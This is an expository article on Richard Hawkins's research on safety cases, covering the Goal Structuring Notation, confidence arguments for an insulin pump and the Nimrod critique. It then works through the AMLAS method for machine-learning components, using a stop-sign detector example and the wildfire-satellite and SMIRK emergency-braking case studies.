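# Richard Hawkins on safety assurance cases for machine learning systems

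## Richard Hawkins and safety cases: an aircraft brake and an insulin pump

Richard Hawkins is a safety engineer at the University of York who works on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers properties such as security.) Hawkins worked as a software safety engineer for the defence company BAE Systems and as a safety adviser in the nuclear industry, and later as a senior research fellow in York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Our team* page. The Centre, a partnership between York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, grew out of that programme and launched in May 2024. Hawkins is now a member of the Centre and a senior lecturer (associate professor) in computer science,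 and leads York's master's course in safety-critical systems engineering, according to his *About Me* page at the university. Much of his recent work concerns machine learning, including AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for components that learn their behaviour from data. He works on this because machine learning is "very different from traditional software, so we need new techniques", as he explains in *From research to practice*. This section starts with his older work on ordinary software and devices because the machine learning methods reuse nearly all of it.

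### Reading a safety argument

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces British industry's use of safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The hope was that making companies argue explicitly for the safety of their systems would help prevent another such disaster. Under prescriptive certification, by contrast, a developer gains approval by showing that it followed the detailed objectives or processes in a standard. Kelly (2003), a York colleague of Hawkins, described a marked shift in Europe away from that model, with developers and operators now having to present well-reasoned arguments of their own. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before approval.

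These arguments are mostly inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion probable but doesn't prove it. They derive from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account, published in the 1950s, in which data support a claim through a "warrant", the reason that kind of data bears on that kind of claim. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study for Britain's research assessment exercise, describes how York engineers first tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly to industrial cases and found that users needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail. This led to the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows the argument as a diagram.

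In the diagram, claims go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and evidence in circles, with context and assumptions to the side. The simplest example in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, starts at the top with the claim that a system is acceptably safe to operate. An arrow leads down to a strategy, "argument over all hazards", with a list of hazards beside it as context. The strategy leads to one claim per hazard, each stating that the designers have mitigated it, and the evidence goes below the hazard claims. Each step gives the reason for believing the one above, so a reader can trace a test report up to the claim it is there to support. The diagram makes a missing step easier to spot, but a neatly drawn argument can still be a bad one.

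### One brake, two routes to approval

In 2013 Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Tim Kelly and John McDermid published a comparison of this approach with the prescriptive one. They assured the software of an aircraft wheel-braking system twice, once with an assurance case and once by following DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance for airborne software. DO-178C sets objectives for planning, developing and verifying software, and the US aviation regulator accepts conformance with it as a way of meeting its software rules. They compared the results on clarity, rationale, amenability to review, predictability and effort, and consulted a small group. They concluded that the approaches complement each other.

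How the two approaches work gives some reason to expect that answer. A developer following DO-178C knows in advance what to produce and roughly what the approver will ask for, but can meet every objective without writing down why those objectives are enough for this particular brake. An assurance case requires the developer to explain why, which takes more writing, and the reviewer may not find the explanation persuasive. Either approach could be easier to review, since a checklist is quicker to get through but an explicit argument shows where the weak link is. The obvious way to combine them is to follow the standard to produce most of the evidence and use the argument to explain why that evidence is enough.

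The 2013 comparison used one brake and a small group, so it cannot show which route leads to fewer accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins returned to wheel-braking software in *Safety Cases*, a 2021 paper on whether the method works. They offered the plausible hypothesis that a more rigorous and clearer argument would have very little effect on safety for rule-based braking software in a piloted airliner. For software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself, they hypothesised that the same effort would reduce software-induced safety events. Their reasoning is that less familiar problems and solutions need more argument and evidence. If that is right, a safety case could do little to improve the safety of the system used in 2013, and the result does not transfer easily to a system that learned its behaviour from data.

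Habli and colleagues also outlined a more conclusive study. It would compare a GSN safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the DO-178C paperwork by counting software-induced safety events over five years of operation. They were unsure whether industry could be persuaded to pay for it.

### The pump: risk on one side, confidence on the other

Evidence can mislead, since testers may run the wrong version of the software or depart from the procedure, and a safety case has to deal with such doubts. According to the 2011 paper by Hawkins and colleagues, the usual practice was to put them in the same argument as everything else, which included anything with any possible bearing on safety. As a result, arguments grew long and rambling, and gaps became hard to see.

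Their remedy was to write two arguments. The risk argument, which the 2011 paper calls the "safety argument", may contain only claims about the system and its parts that have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. The reasons for believing those claims, such as the quality of the tests or the review of a document, go into a separate confidence argument.

The running example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the strategy is to argue for this by covering each credible hazard. The supporting claims are that the designers have adequately mitigated the risks of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar), infection, electric shock and allergic reaction. The hypoglycaemia branch then divides according to how the pump can deliver too much insulin: in the steady background flow, in the larger dose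 at a meal, or while someone is priming the pump.

Every link in the diagram asserts something that could be false. An assurance claim point, drawn as a small black rectangle on the link, shows where a confidence argument has to back the assertion up. There are three sorts:

- *Asserted inference.* The link from the top claim to the hazard claims carries the assertion that dealing with low blood sugar, high blood sugar, infection and the other listed hazards is enough to make the pump adequately safe.
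- *Asserted context.* The link to the hazard list carries the assertion that the list is complete and correct.
- *Asserted solution.* The link from a claim to its evidence carries the assertion that the evidence is good enough. The published part of the pump argument stops before it reaches any evidence, so the paper's example is a set of stress tests on a component. The confidence argument must show that this type of test suits the claim and that the testers followed the procedure faithfully.

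Further down, the pump argument separates infusions that the patient commanded from those the patient did not. Some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and the definition of "commanded" given as context has to make clear which branch covers a dose that an attacker triggers that way. Otherwise, both branches may omit the hazard.

A confidence argument has to persuade a sceptic that there are grounds for the assertion, that its authors have looked for gaps in their knowledge, and that the remaining gaps, called assurance deficits, are tolerable. For example, the whole argument for the pump relies on its design document to describe the device, but a patient might alter the pump and make the document inaccurate. The 2011 paper accepts this deficit on two grounds. The first is that patients are generally responsible and nobody has reported tampering. The second is that the pump's own consistency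 checks would very probably detect an alteration and raise an alarm, so the rest of the argument does not depend much on patients leaving the pump unaltered. The second ground is stronger, because there would also be no reports of tampering if nobody were collecting them.

Where a deficit is not tolerable, the engineers can redesign the system, restrict its use, add independent evidence to the risk argument or strengthen the confidence argument. They cannot remove every deficit, so they have to use expert judgement rather than calculation to decide when the cost of removing one outweighs the risk it carries. Hawkins and colleagues concede that a confidence argument for every link may be impractical in large systems, and recommend starting with the links that matter most for reducing risk. They report that early experience with the split gave clearer and smaller core arguments, but they give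 no measurements.

### Nimrod and Nancy Leveson

The best-known failure of a safety case was already public by then. On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft, caught fire in flight on a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft type, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), which the government commissioned, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers". It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Another passage, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, attributes the poor work to a widespread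 assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Because the conclusion was assumed from the start, the work became a paperwork exercise.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to safety cases more generally. The 2025 paper by Hawkins draws three complaints from Leveson's work and the Nimrod Review. Confirmation bias leads people who set out to show that a system is safe to collect supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. After-the-fact assurance means writing the case once the design is finished, when its findings can't easily change anything. And a safety case written to satisfy a documentation requirement goes unused.

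Leveson's other objections are harder to answer by improving the method. In a 2014 message to a system-safety mailing list, in the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson pointed out that reviewers suffer from confirmation bias too, and that no regulator can be expert in every form of argument a company might submit. Staffing is also a problem. Norway had about 100 people working on audit and compliance for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson also noted that few objective studies had compared safety cases with other ways of regulating, and that civil aviation, which has some of the best accident statistics, relies on prescriptive rules.

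The aviation comparison is weaker than it looks, because aviation and oil drilling differ in far more than their paperwork. Leveson had warned in the same thread that linking national accident rates to styles of regulation is "dicey at best". An earlier comparison was criticised for a similar reason. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates, and Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement". The request for evidence remains valid however one interprets the accident figures.

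The two sides read Nimrod differently. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* attributes the accident partly to the use of safety cases, through a culture of "paper safety". Hawkins stresses Haddon-Cave's judgement that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. The review supports both readings. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases reformed rather than abolished, and in December 2009 welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But the belief that a good safety case would have found the fire risk is counterfactual, and one accident can't show how often good safety cases find such risks.

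### Hawkins's reply

Hawkins gives his own answer in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, which he wrote alone. Its premise is that the field needs a better process for using existing notations and software tools, not more of them, although much of the research effort has gone into creating them. The Nimrod Review gives this some support, since Haddon-Cave found that the purpose of safety cases was clear but practical guidance on constructing them was limited. Hawkins sets out a six-stage process and applies it to an insulin pump much like the one from 2011.

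In Stage 1 the developer builds a single level of the risk argument. For the pump, the developer states the top claim, defines "routine use" and "adequately safe", and writes one claim for each hazard in the hazard log, which lists only low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before adding the next level, the developer must stop and look for reasons why this one might be wrong.

That search is Stage 2, and it covers two kinds of challenge. A rebutting challenge offers evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a record that a failure has happened when the claim is that it cannot. An undercutting challenge gives reason to doubt the warrant, Toulmin's term for the connection between the support and the claim. The claim may still be true, but the argument no longer gives good reason to believe it. In Stage 3 the developer chooses a response to each challenge. The developer may rebut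 it, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an argument about operation, or monitor for trouble once the system is in use. In Stage 4 the developer carries out the responses, then returns to Stage 1 for the next level down.

For the pump, the search finds five problems. One is that the design document might not match the pump as manufactured, so Hawkins adds a confidence argument about the engineers' qualifications, the reviews and the control of documents. Another is that a user might modify the pump, which the developers rebut with tests showing that it is tamper-proof. In 2011 this concern stayed in the case as a tolerated deficit. A third is that people might use the pump in ways that the user's guide does not describe, which design work cannot settle. Here Hawkins adds an operational claim point, taken from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety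 Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024), to link the designers' risk argument to a separate argument that the operators maintain. The operators' argument covers training and audits, and part of its evidence cannot exist until patients have the pump.

The remaining two problems concern the hazard log. The first is that the log might be incomplete, which Hawkins addresses with a confidence argument about how the team identified hazards and a scheme for reporting new ones. The second is that the log omits a known hazard, since experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients react to the materials. Hawkins therefore adds allergic reaction to the log and gives it its own claim. The 2011 pump's list included allergic reaction from the start. It also included electric shock, which the 2025 example never adds. Both pumps are simplified illustrations and may differ in design, but the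 omission is a fair reminder that working through the stages does not by itself produce a complete list.

Stage 5 is an independent review by people who took no part in writing the safety case. It can follow any cycle of the first four stages. Stage 6 continues for the life of the system. The operator watches for counter-evidence and for changes such as longer operating hours, and updates the case in response. If necessary, the operator restricts or halts operation while updating it.

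This is a convincing answer to after-the-fact assurance, since the challenges arise while the design can still change. It does less to counter confirmation bias. Hawkins asks developers to concentrate on significant challenges, accepts that they will find none at some levels, and says that checking itself builds confidence. A team as sure of its aircraft as the Nimrod team could go through Stage 2 in good faith, find nothing significant and become more confident. Independent review is meant to catch that, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser. The claim that new notation is unnecessary also needs some qualification, because the method uses assurance claim points, operational claim points and GSN's symbols for challenges. All three are additions to the original notation, and Hawkins helped to devise the first two.

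The 2025 paper does not answer the complaint that there is little evidence that safety cases work. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues made that complaint in 2021, when they called the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases "weak". They added that the same could be said of most safety activities, so the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and under what conditions. They also asked anyone proposing a new method to state the need it meets, how it should work and how to evaluate it, and warned that a merely illustrative example has "no external validity". The 2025 paper states the need clearly and gives a plausible mechanism, but its insulin pump is only an illustrative example, with no comparison group and no outcome to measure. Hawkins leaves validation to later work, on more complex systems and with independent safety case developers assessing whether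 they can apply the method.

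## AMLAS step by step: a detector for stop signs

For ordinary software, engineers write a specification of what the program must do, programmers write code to match, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising a stop sign in a video frame, because nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that a stop sign might produce. Developers instead collect images, label the signs in them and train a model until its answers match the labels, so the data partly serve as the specification. When the model fails a test, there is no faulty line of code to correct, and it is hard to tell which change to the training would help.

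York's first response was a set of argument patterns, reusable templates whose blanks the developer fills in for a particular system. A 2019 pattern dealt with models that diagnose retinal disease. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) added templates for the confidence arguments and a process for producing the evidence to fill them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) then set out the full six-stage method. The method mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before anyone uses them.

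*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, works through the example of a component that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. The example is illustrative and contains no measurements from a real detector. Each AMLAS stage produces documents that fill in one part of the safety argument.

| Stage | Main documents | Claim they support |
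|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements for the model, with validation results | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the component's requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, three data sets, a log, validation results | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
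| 4. Learning | The model, a development log, internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and a justification of the verification data | The model meets each requirement on inputs that its developers never used |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, a platform report, integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements once installed |

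AMLAS keeps the split between risk and confidence that Hawkins and Kelly proposed for the insulin pump. The arguments about data and learning are confidence arguments, attached to the main argument at assurance claim points. Good data are a reason to believe the test results, though they do not directly make the car safe.

### Scoping: three requirements for the detector

In Stage 1 the safety engineers work out what the car needs from the detector, whatever technology the developers later choose. They might start by estimating how many stop signs a careful and competent human driver would miss in 1,000 miles. They divide that by the number of stop signs on such a journey to get an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many frames, and a separate decision component combines the detector's results, so the engineers can calculate how many frames the detector has to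 get right. They also need to know how far from the sign the car must start to brake, which depends on its top speed and how well it brakes in bad conditions.

Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

- *SR1.* The detector correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres.
- *SR2.* The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1% in each frame. A car that stops for no reason invites a collision from behind.
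- *SR3.* The detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, since at a complicated junction a sign in the wrong place may seem to apply to the wrong road.

They publish no figures for the earlier steps, so a reader can follow how someone would reach 95% but cannot check it.

At an assumed 30 mph, or about 13.4 metres a second, a car takes about 6 seconds to travel 80 metres. At an assumed 25 frames a second, its camera records about 149 frames in that time, and SR1 allows the detector to miss 5% of them, or about 7. Seven misses scattered over the approach do little harm, because the next frame arrives 0.04 seconds later, but seven in a row leave the car without a detection for 0.28 seconds, during which it travels nearly 4 metres.

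It gets much worse if the testers pool frames from many signs. A detector could then miss one sign in twenty for the entire approach, find the other nineteen in every frame and still score 95%. Misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a branch or glare that obscures the sign in one usually obscures it in the next. The words "any stop sign" in SR1 suggest that the 95% applies to each sign separately, but an explicit limit on consecutive misses would be safer.

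SR2 needs similar care because, at the same frame rate, an error rate just under 1% means a false stop sign about every four seconds. This is tolerable only if the decision component waits for the same detection in several frames. An advertising board that resembles a stop sign could cause false detections in all of them.

The Stage 1 argument includes the explicit assumption that the safety engineers gave the detector the right requirements. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to support that assumption.

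### Requirements: from metres to a score

In Stage 2, developers translate the component's requirements into quantities they can measure on a model, because they cannot train a model directly on a requirement such as "within 1.2 metres of its true position". These quantities cover performance and robustness, the ability to keep performing when conditions change. Domain experts then review the translation, or engineers simulate a system that meets the new requirements and observe what happens.

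The example measures performance with mean average precision, a common score for object detectors. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a confidence score. Testers count the box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is a large enough fraction of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the proportion of reported signs that are real, and recall is the proportion of real signs that the detector reports. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a perfect detector scores 1. The "mean" is taken over object classes, so it makes no difference when stop signs are the only class.

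The performance requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the model meets MLR1 across a set range of weather, lighting and other conditions.

This translation is the weakest step in the example, because a score of 0.90 does not establish any of the three component requirements. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 90% of the frames that contain one, with no false alarms, and misses it in the other 10% however low the developers set the confidence threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes MLR1 but fails SR1. Precision is also weak evidence for SR2, which is a rate per frame, because most frames on a real road contain no stop sign.

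The gap is widest for SR3, because overlap is measured in the image and SR3 concerns metres on the road. If the car judged distance only from the apparent size of the sign, an error of about 1.5% in the width of the box would put its estimate off by 1.2 metres at 80 metres. Testers commonly accept boxes that overlap the true one by only half, and MLR1 does not specify how much overlap is enough.

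Paterson and colleagues recognise that the threshold needs justification. They require developers to show that a model meeting it satisfies all three component requirements, and to calculate real distances from the video images in the development data. Specifically, developers are to show that an overlap poor enough to violate MLR1 also violates SR3. As worded, this check would show that 0.90 is not needlessly strict, but the safety case needs the converse, that any detector that violates SR3 also violates MLR1.

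The simplest remedy is to measure SR1, SR2 and SR3 directly and use average precision only to compare models. Later in the example, the developers come closer to this by choosing between models on SR1 and SR2 and checking all three requirements in the final tests. Hawkins and colleagues had already warned in the 2021 guidance that relying too much on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

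### Data: four properties and 1,728 combinations

In Stage 3 the developers write requirements for the data, as they would for a part from a supplier, and then check the data against them. The requirements cover the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

Data are relevant if they resemble what the system will encounter in use. In the example, the images must be representative of those from the car's own camera and show only signs found on UK roads. The developers used images from a different camera, which they justify by saying that it performs comparably and has the same resolution. The images also come from Germany, so the developers remove any containing signs that don't apply in Britain. The remaining images still show German roads, where traffic keeps to the right rather than the left as in Britain.

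Accuracy concerns the labels and how people collected and processed the images. Each box must contain the whole stop sign, even where something hides part of it, so the developers train the labelling staff and check a random sample of their work. Labels can matter as much as the model. The 2021 guidance cites a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after the researchers replaced labels chosen by a majority vote of three specialists with labels the specialists agreed on through adjudication.

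Balance usually means having similar numbers of examples in each class. In the stop sign example, the data must include equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. The developers have too many speed limit signs, so they discard some. They have too few of certain wildlife warnings, so they merge those into one class. Data with equal classes can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

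Completeness is the hardest property to achieve. It requires examples across the conditions that the robustness requirement covers, and the stop-sign example lists six:

- rain, fog and the angle of glare, with four levels each
- ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to the sign, with three levels each

That gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If each needed 100 images of a stop sign, the total would be 172,800 images, not counting images of other signs. The data requirement covers only "viable" combinations, which removes some, but many of the rest are rare or dangerous to photograph.

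In the example, the developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They then have enough images of heavy rain, but may still have none of a half-hidden sign in heavy rain after dark. According to the 2021 guidance, completeness is impossible for most practical systems, so developers should identify the gaps and explain why they do not undermine the safety of the result.

The developers use the development data to train and tune the model, and the internal test data to compare candidates. A separate team collects a third set, the verification data, and keeps it from the developers until a model is ready for release. Otherwise the developers could adjust the model until it passed on those particular images without improving it on similar ones. The verification data is harder to keep secret over repeated attempts, because the developers learn something about it each time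 the model fails and is sent back for more work. A careful team would therefore collect some new verification images for each attempt.

### Learning: choosing between models

In Stage 4, the developers train the model. They choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because it has worked in other driving applications. To save time and computing, they start from a network already trained for an autonomous truck. They record these choices and their reasons in a development log, which becomes the main evidence that they developed the model properly.

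The truck network is a good test of how seriously a developer takes the log. The authors reason that the two vehicles meet similar driving scenes, so the old model's settings should be a good starting point. But those settings came from the truck's data, which nobody has checked against the four properties from Stage 3. A truck's camera probably also sits higher than a car's, and the 2021 guidance uses camera position as an example of what makes data relevant. A reviewer could reasonably ask for evidence about the original data as well as the new images.

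Training involves chance, so repeated runs produce different models, and several may pass the internal tests. The developers plot the candidates by how often they miss signs and how often they report false ones. They discard any candidate if another does better on one measure and no worse on the other. To choose among the rest, they judge whether a missed sign or a false one does more harm in a single frame, and they record that judgement too.

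### Verification: looking for failure

In Stage 5, a team independent of the developers tries to make the model fail. The team's verification data should over-represent realistic but difficult cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light, and need not be balanced or complete. The team may alter existing images to create cases it cannot photograph.

Testing on deliberately difficult images is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting percentages cannot be used to estimate SR1 and SR2, which are frequencies on the road. The team also needs a sample of ordinary driving, and should judge its size by the number of signs rather than frames, because 149 frames of one approach to a sign amount to little more than one encounter.

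The team tests fog separately because it is particularly difficult for the car's sensors. They add increasing amounts of simulated fog to the verification images and plot how the model's score falls. In the published plot, the score drops below 0.90 once the fog level passes 0.5. Paterson and colleagues label the plot illustrative, so 0.5 is not a measured limit. If fog in normal operation stays below the level at which a real model fails, the developers can argue that the model is sufficiently robust to fog.

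Before anyone relied on such a plot, somebody would have to convert the fog level, which is a setting in a mathematical model of fog, into visibility in metres. They would also need data on human drivers, which the plot doesn't include, because the stated aim is for the detector to be no worse than a highly competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog.

Testing covers only the images the team tries, but formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. For image models the property is usually local robustness, meaning that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given image. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these techniques could not yet handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications.

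For object detectors, that still looks right in late 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call the verification of neural networks "an open problem". Size alone is no longer a good guide to the difficulty, since the competition includes tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Researchers are attempting to verify networks that large, though their tools may not succeed. The competition's traffic-sign networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters and classify a small picture of a single sign, which is easier than finding signs in a street scene. The competition also has a YOLO task, but it uses a simplified form of the detector.

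Detectors are harder to reason about than classifiers because they must locate objects as well as name them, and then discard duplicate boxes. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) say in *LipSSD* that defences with formal guarantees for object detectors are still at an early stage.

Even a successful proof might not cover the danger that matters. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a guarantee that the answer stays the same when no pixel value changes by more than 0.06 gives little assurance about rain. The fog test partly addresses this with DeepCert, a tool that can prove that simulated fog below a given level will not cause a misclassification. The proof covers only the images in the verification set and depends on the fog model being realistic. It also applies to the label the detector gives a sign, not to the position of the box around it, for which the authors propose a separate method.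 Testing therefore has to supply most of the evidence for a detector like this one.

### Deployment: the compressed model

So far the engineers have verified the model on their own computers. In Stage 6 they install it on the car's hardware, connect it to the camera and the decision component, and check whether the earlier results still hold. They begin with a log of assumptions about the hardware, the sensors, the supporting software and the conditions the car will meet.

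In the example, the hardware is as planned but the software is not. The developers trained the model with TensorFlow, a standard machine learning library, but the car needs TensorFlow Lite, a version for small devices. The conversion stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision, which saves memory but can change its outputs. The compressed model is therefore different from the one that passed Stage 5, so the engineers have to repeat the verification on the car's own hardware and show that SR1, SR2 and SR3 still hold. For the same reason, a formal proof about the original model may not hold for the compressed one.

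The deployment argument also depends on monitoring for as long as the car is in service. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the wider setting that might make the requirements out of date. Online monitoring compares the detector's performance with its requirements while the car drives, so that the car can switch to another component or a safer mode if performance falls. Missed signs are difficult to detect this way because the car has no label showing that a sign was there. It would need indirect evidence, such as a map that shows a stop sign at that junction or a check that the fog is thicker than in any of the tests. Paterson and colleagues list developing such monitors among the open questions.

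## AMLAS in use: a wildfire satellite, emergency braking and the question of certification

Two published cases, unlike the stop-sign example, apply all six stages of AMLAS with trained models and real test results. Hawkins worked on the first but not the second.

### A satellite that looks for wildfires

For *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (2023), Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues worked with the Glasgow company Craft Prospect on a planned system of eight small satellites that would watch Oregon for fires. A neural network on each satellite would mark the pixels that show active fire, and the satellite would then send the ground station a short text alert with the place and time. Sending thirty alerts would take 0.12 seconds, while sending thirty full images would take about eight minutes, which is as long as the satellite stays in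 range.

The safety assessment found two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they go to one that does not exist. A false alarm is dangerous because it ties up crews, and because operators who see too many may start ignoring alerts. The team set four requirements for the whole system:

- locate an active fire within 200 metres of its true position
- inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting
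- identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures
- raise no more than 52 false alerts a month

The 3-hour limit depends mainly on how often a satellite passes over and how fast messages travel, so the network helps to meet only the other three.

The limit on false alerts comes from FIRMS, NASA's fire-alert service, which reports about 5,000 wildfires in the United States in an average month, about 52 of them falsely. Hawkins and colleagues adopted this national figure for a system that would watch only Oregon, which has less than 3% of the country's area. A new service could therefore meet the limit and still be much worse than FIRMS. Limiting the proportion of false alerts to about 1% would have suited a smaller area better.

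The internal tests used 1,000 image tiles, each 48 pixels square, and found no false positives. But the team counted a tile as a false positive only if the overlap between the network's "no fire" area and the true one scored below 0.99. On a tile with no fire, the network can wrongly mark up to 23 of the 2,304 pixels as fire without the tile counting as a false positive. At 30 metres to a pixel, those 23 pixels cover about two hectares, while the system's scope includes real fires as small as one pixel.

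A separate organisation then collected verification images from New Zealand, North Dakota, Greater Tokyo, southern New England and the Canadian prairie. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections in each. It also failed on one non-urban image, where it put the fire in the wrong place, and the team could not explain why. Hawkins and colleagues said the safety case should document the detector as unsuitable for urban areas.

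Restricting use is a legitimate response, but the team's list of conditions still includes urban land, and Oregon has cities. Somebody would have to filter out urban alerts and then justify how alerts are handled at the edge of a town, where a missed wildfire could do the most harm. The team knew early on that the automatically produced training labels might mark intense heat in towns as fire, and accepted this as a small error in a large data set. Nobody has shown that the labels caused the urban failures, but if they did, the remedy is to correct them and train again.

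For the last stage, the team simulated satellite passes using the intended hardware and real images of Oregon. It had planned to compare the results with FIRMS, but the two sets of images came from different times, so the team judged the network's 921 detections by eye. Many pixels were ambiguous, so the team counted the errors under three rules of increasing strictness.

| Rule for ambiguous pixels | Missed fires | False alerts |
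|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The missed fires come to less than 1% even under the strictest rule, well inside the 5% allowed. Hawkins and colleagues describe the 96 false alerts as marginally missing the limit of 52, although 96 is nearly double that limit. They also compare a count from simulated passes with a monthly limit without converting one into the other. The moderate and critical counts of false alerts are about 3% and 10% of detections, against roughly 1% for FIRMS, so the new system looks as good as FIRMS only under the generous rule.

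The location requirement has a gap too. The team translated 200 metres into 6 pixels, or 180 metres, and found that the network's predictions were always within that distance of the labelled fire. But the team's data requirements also let a label extend 6 pixels beyond the real fire. If the two errors are in the same direction, an alert could be 360 metres off and still pass both checks. The abandoned comparison with FIRMS was supposed to test positions on the ground, which inspecting the images cannot do.

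The network had not flown on any satellite when the paper appeared, and the University of York's project page, *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, describes a demonstration system tested in a mission simulator. Readers can find these weaknesses, which an accuracy figure alone would have hidden, and that counts in favour of AMLAS.

### Braking for pedestrians in a simulator

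The second case comes from Sweden. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a two-year project in which research institutes and companies built SMIRK, an emergency braking system for country roads, and published the software, the data and the whole safety case for its ML component. They believe the project is the first complete use of AMLAS without its inventors, although the inventors gave the team a workshop. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle.

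A radar detects objects less than four seconds from a collision. A YOLO detector then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. Before the car brakes, a second network, which the team calls a safety cage, reproduces that part of the image. It was trained on pictures of pedestrians and reproduces unfamiliar things badly, so the system rejects the detection if the error is large. The cage is meant to prevent "ghost braking", when the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but has almost no chance of counteracting a sudden stop.

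The team began with a hazard workshop under ISO 21448, a car-industry standard for dangers that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough. It then produced the 34 documents that AMLAS calls for, and reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification. It adapted most of the numerical targets from earlier work on pedestrian detection that Hawkins co-wrote, and took the 93% in the first row below from an example in the AMLAS guidance. These are the results on the verification images:

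| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector fails the third requirement without the cage, but the cage increases the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 are of adult men, 203 of children and 13 of women, although Borg and colleagues identify children as the hardest group, mostly because distant children occupy so few pixels. The verification images show the three groups in nearly equal numbers. If they also appear at similar distances, SMIRK misses men in about 8% of images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit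 that it meets on average. In the internal tests the cage rejected only 10 more images of men, so something in the new images triggered the rejections, perhaps a single figure from the simulator's catalogue.

The last row sets a limit on runs of misses, which the stop-sign example lacked. The team's written requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. With the cage, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

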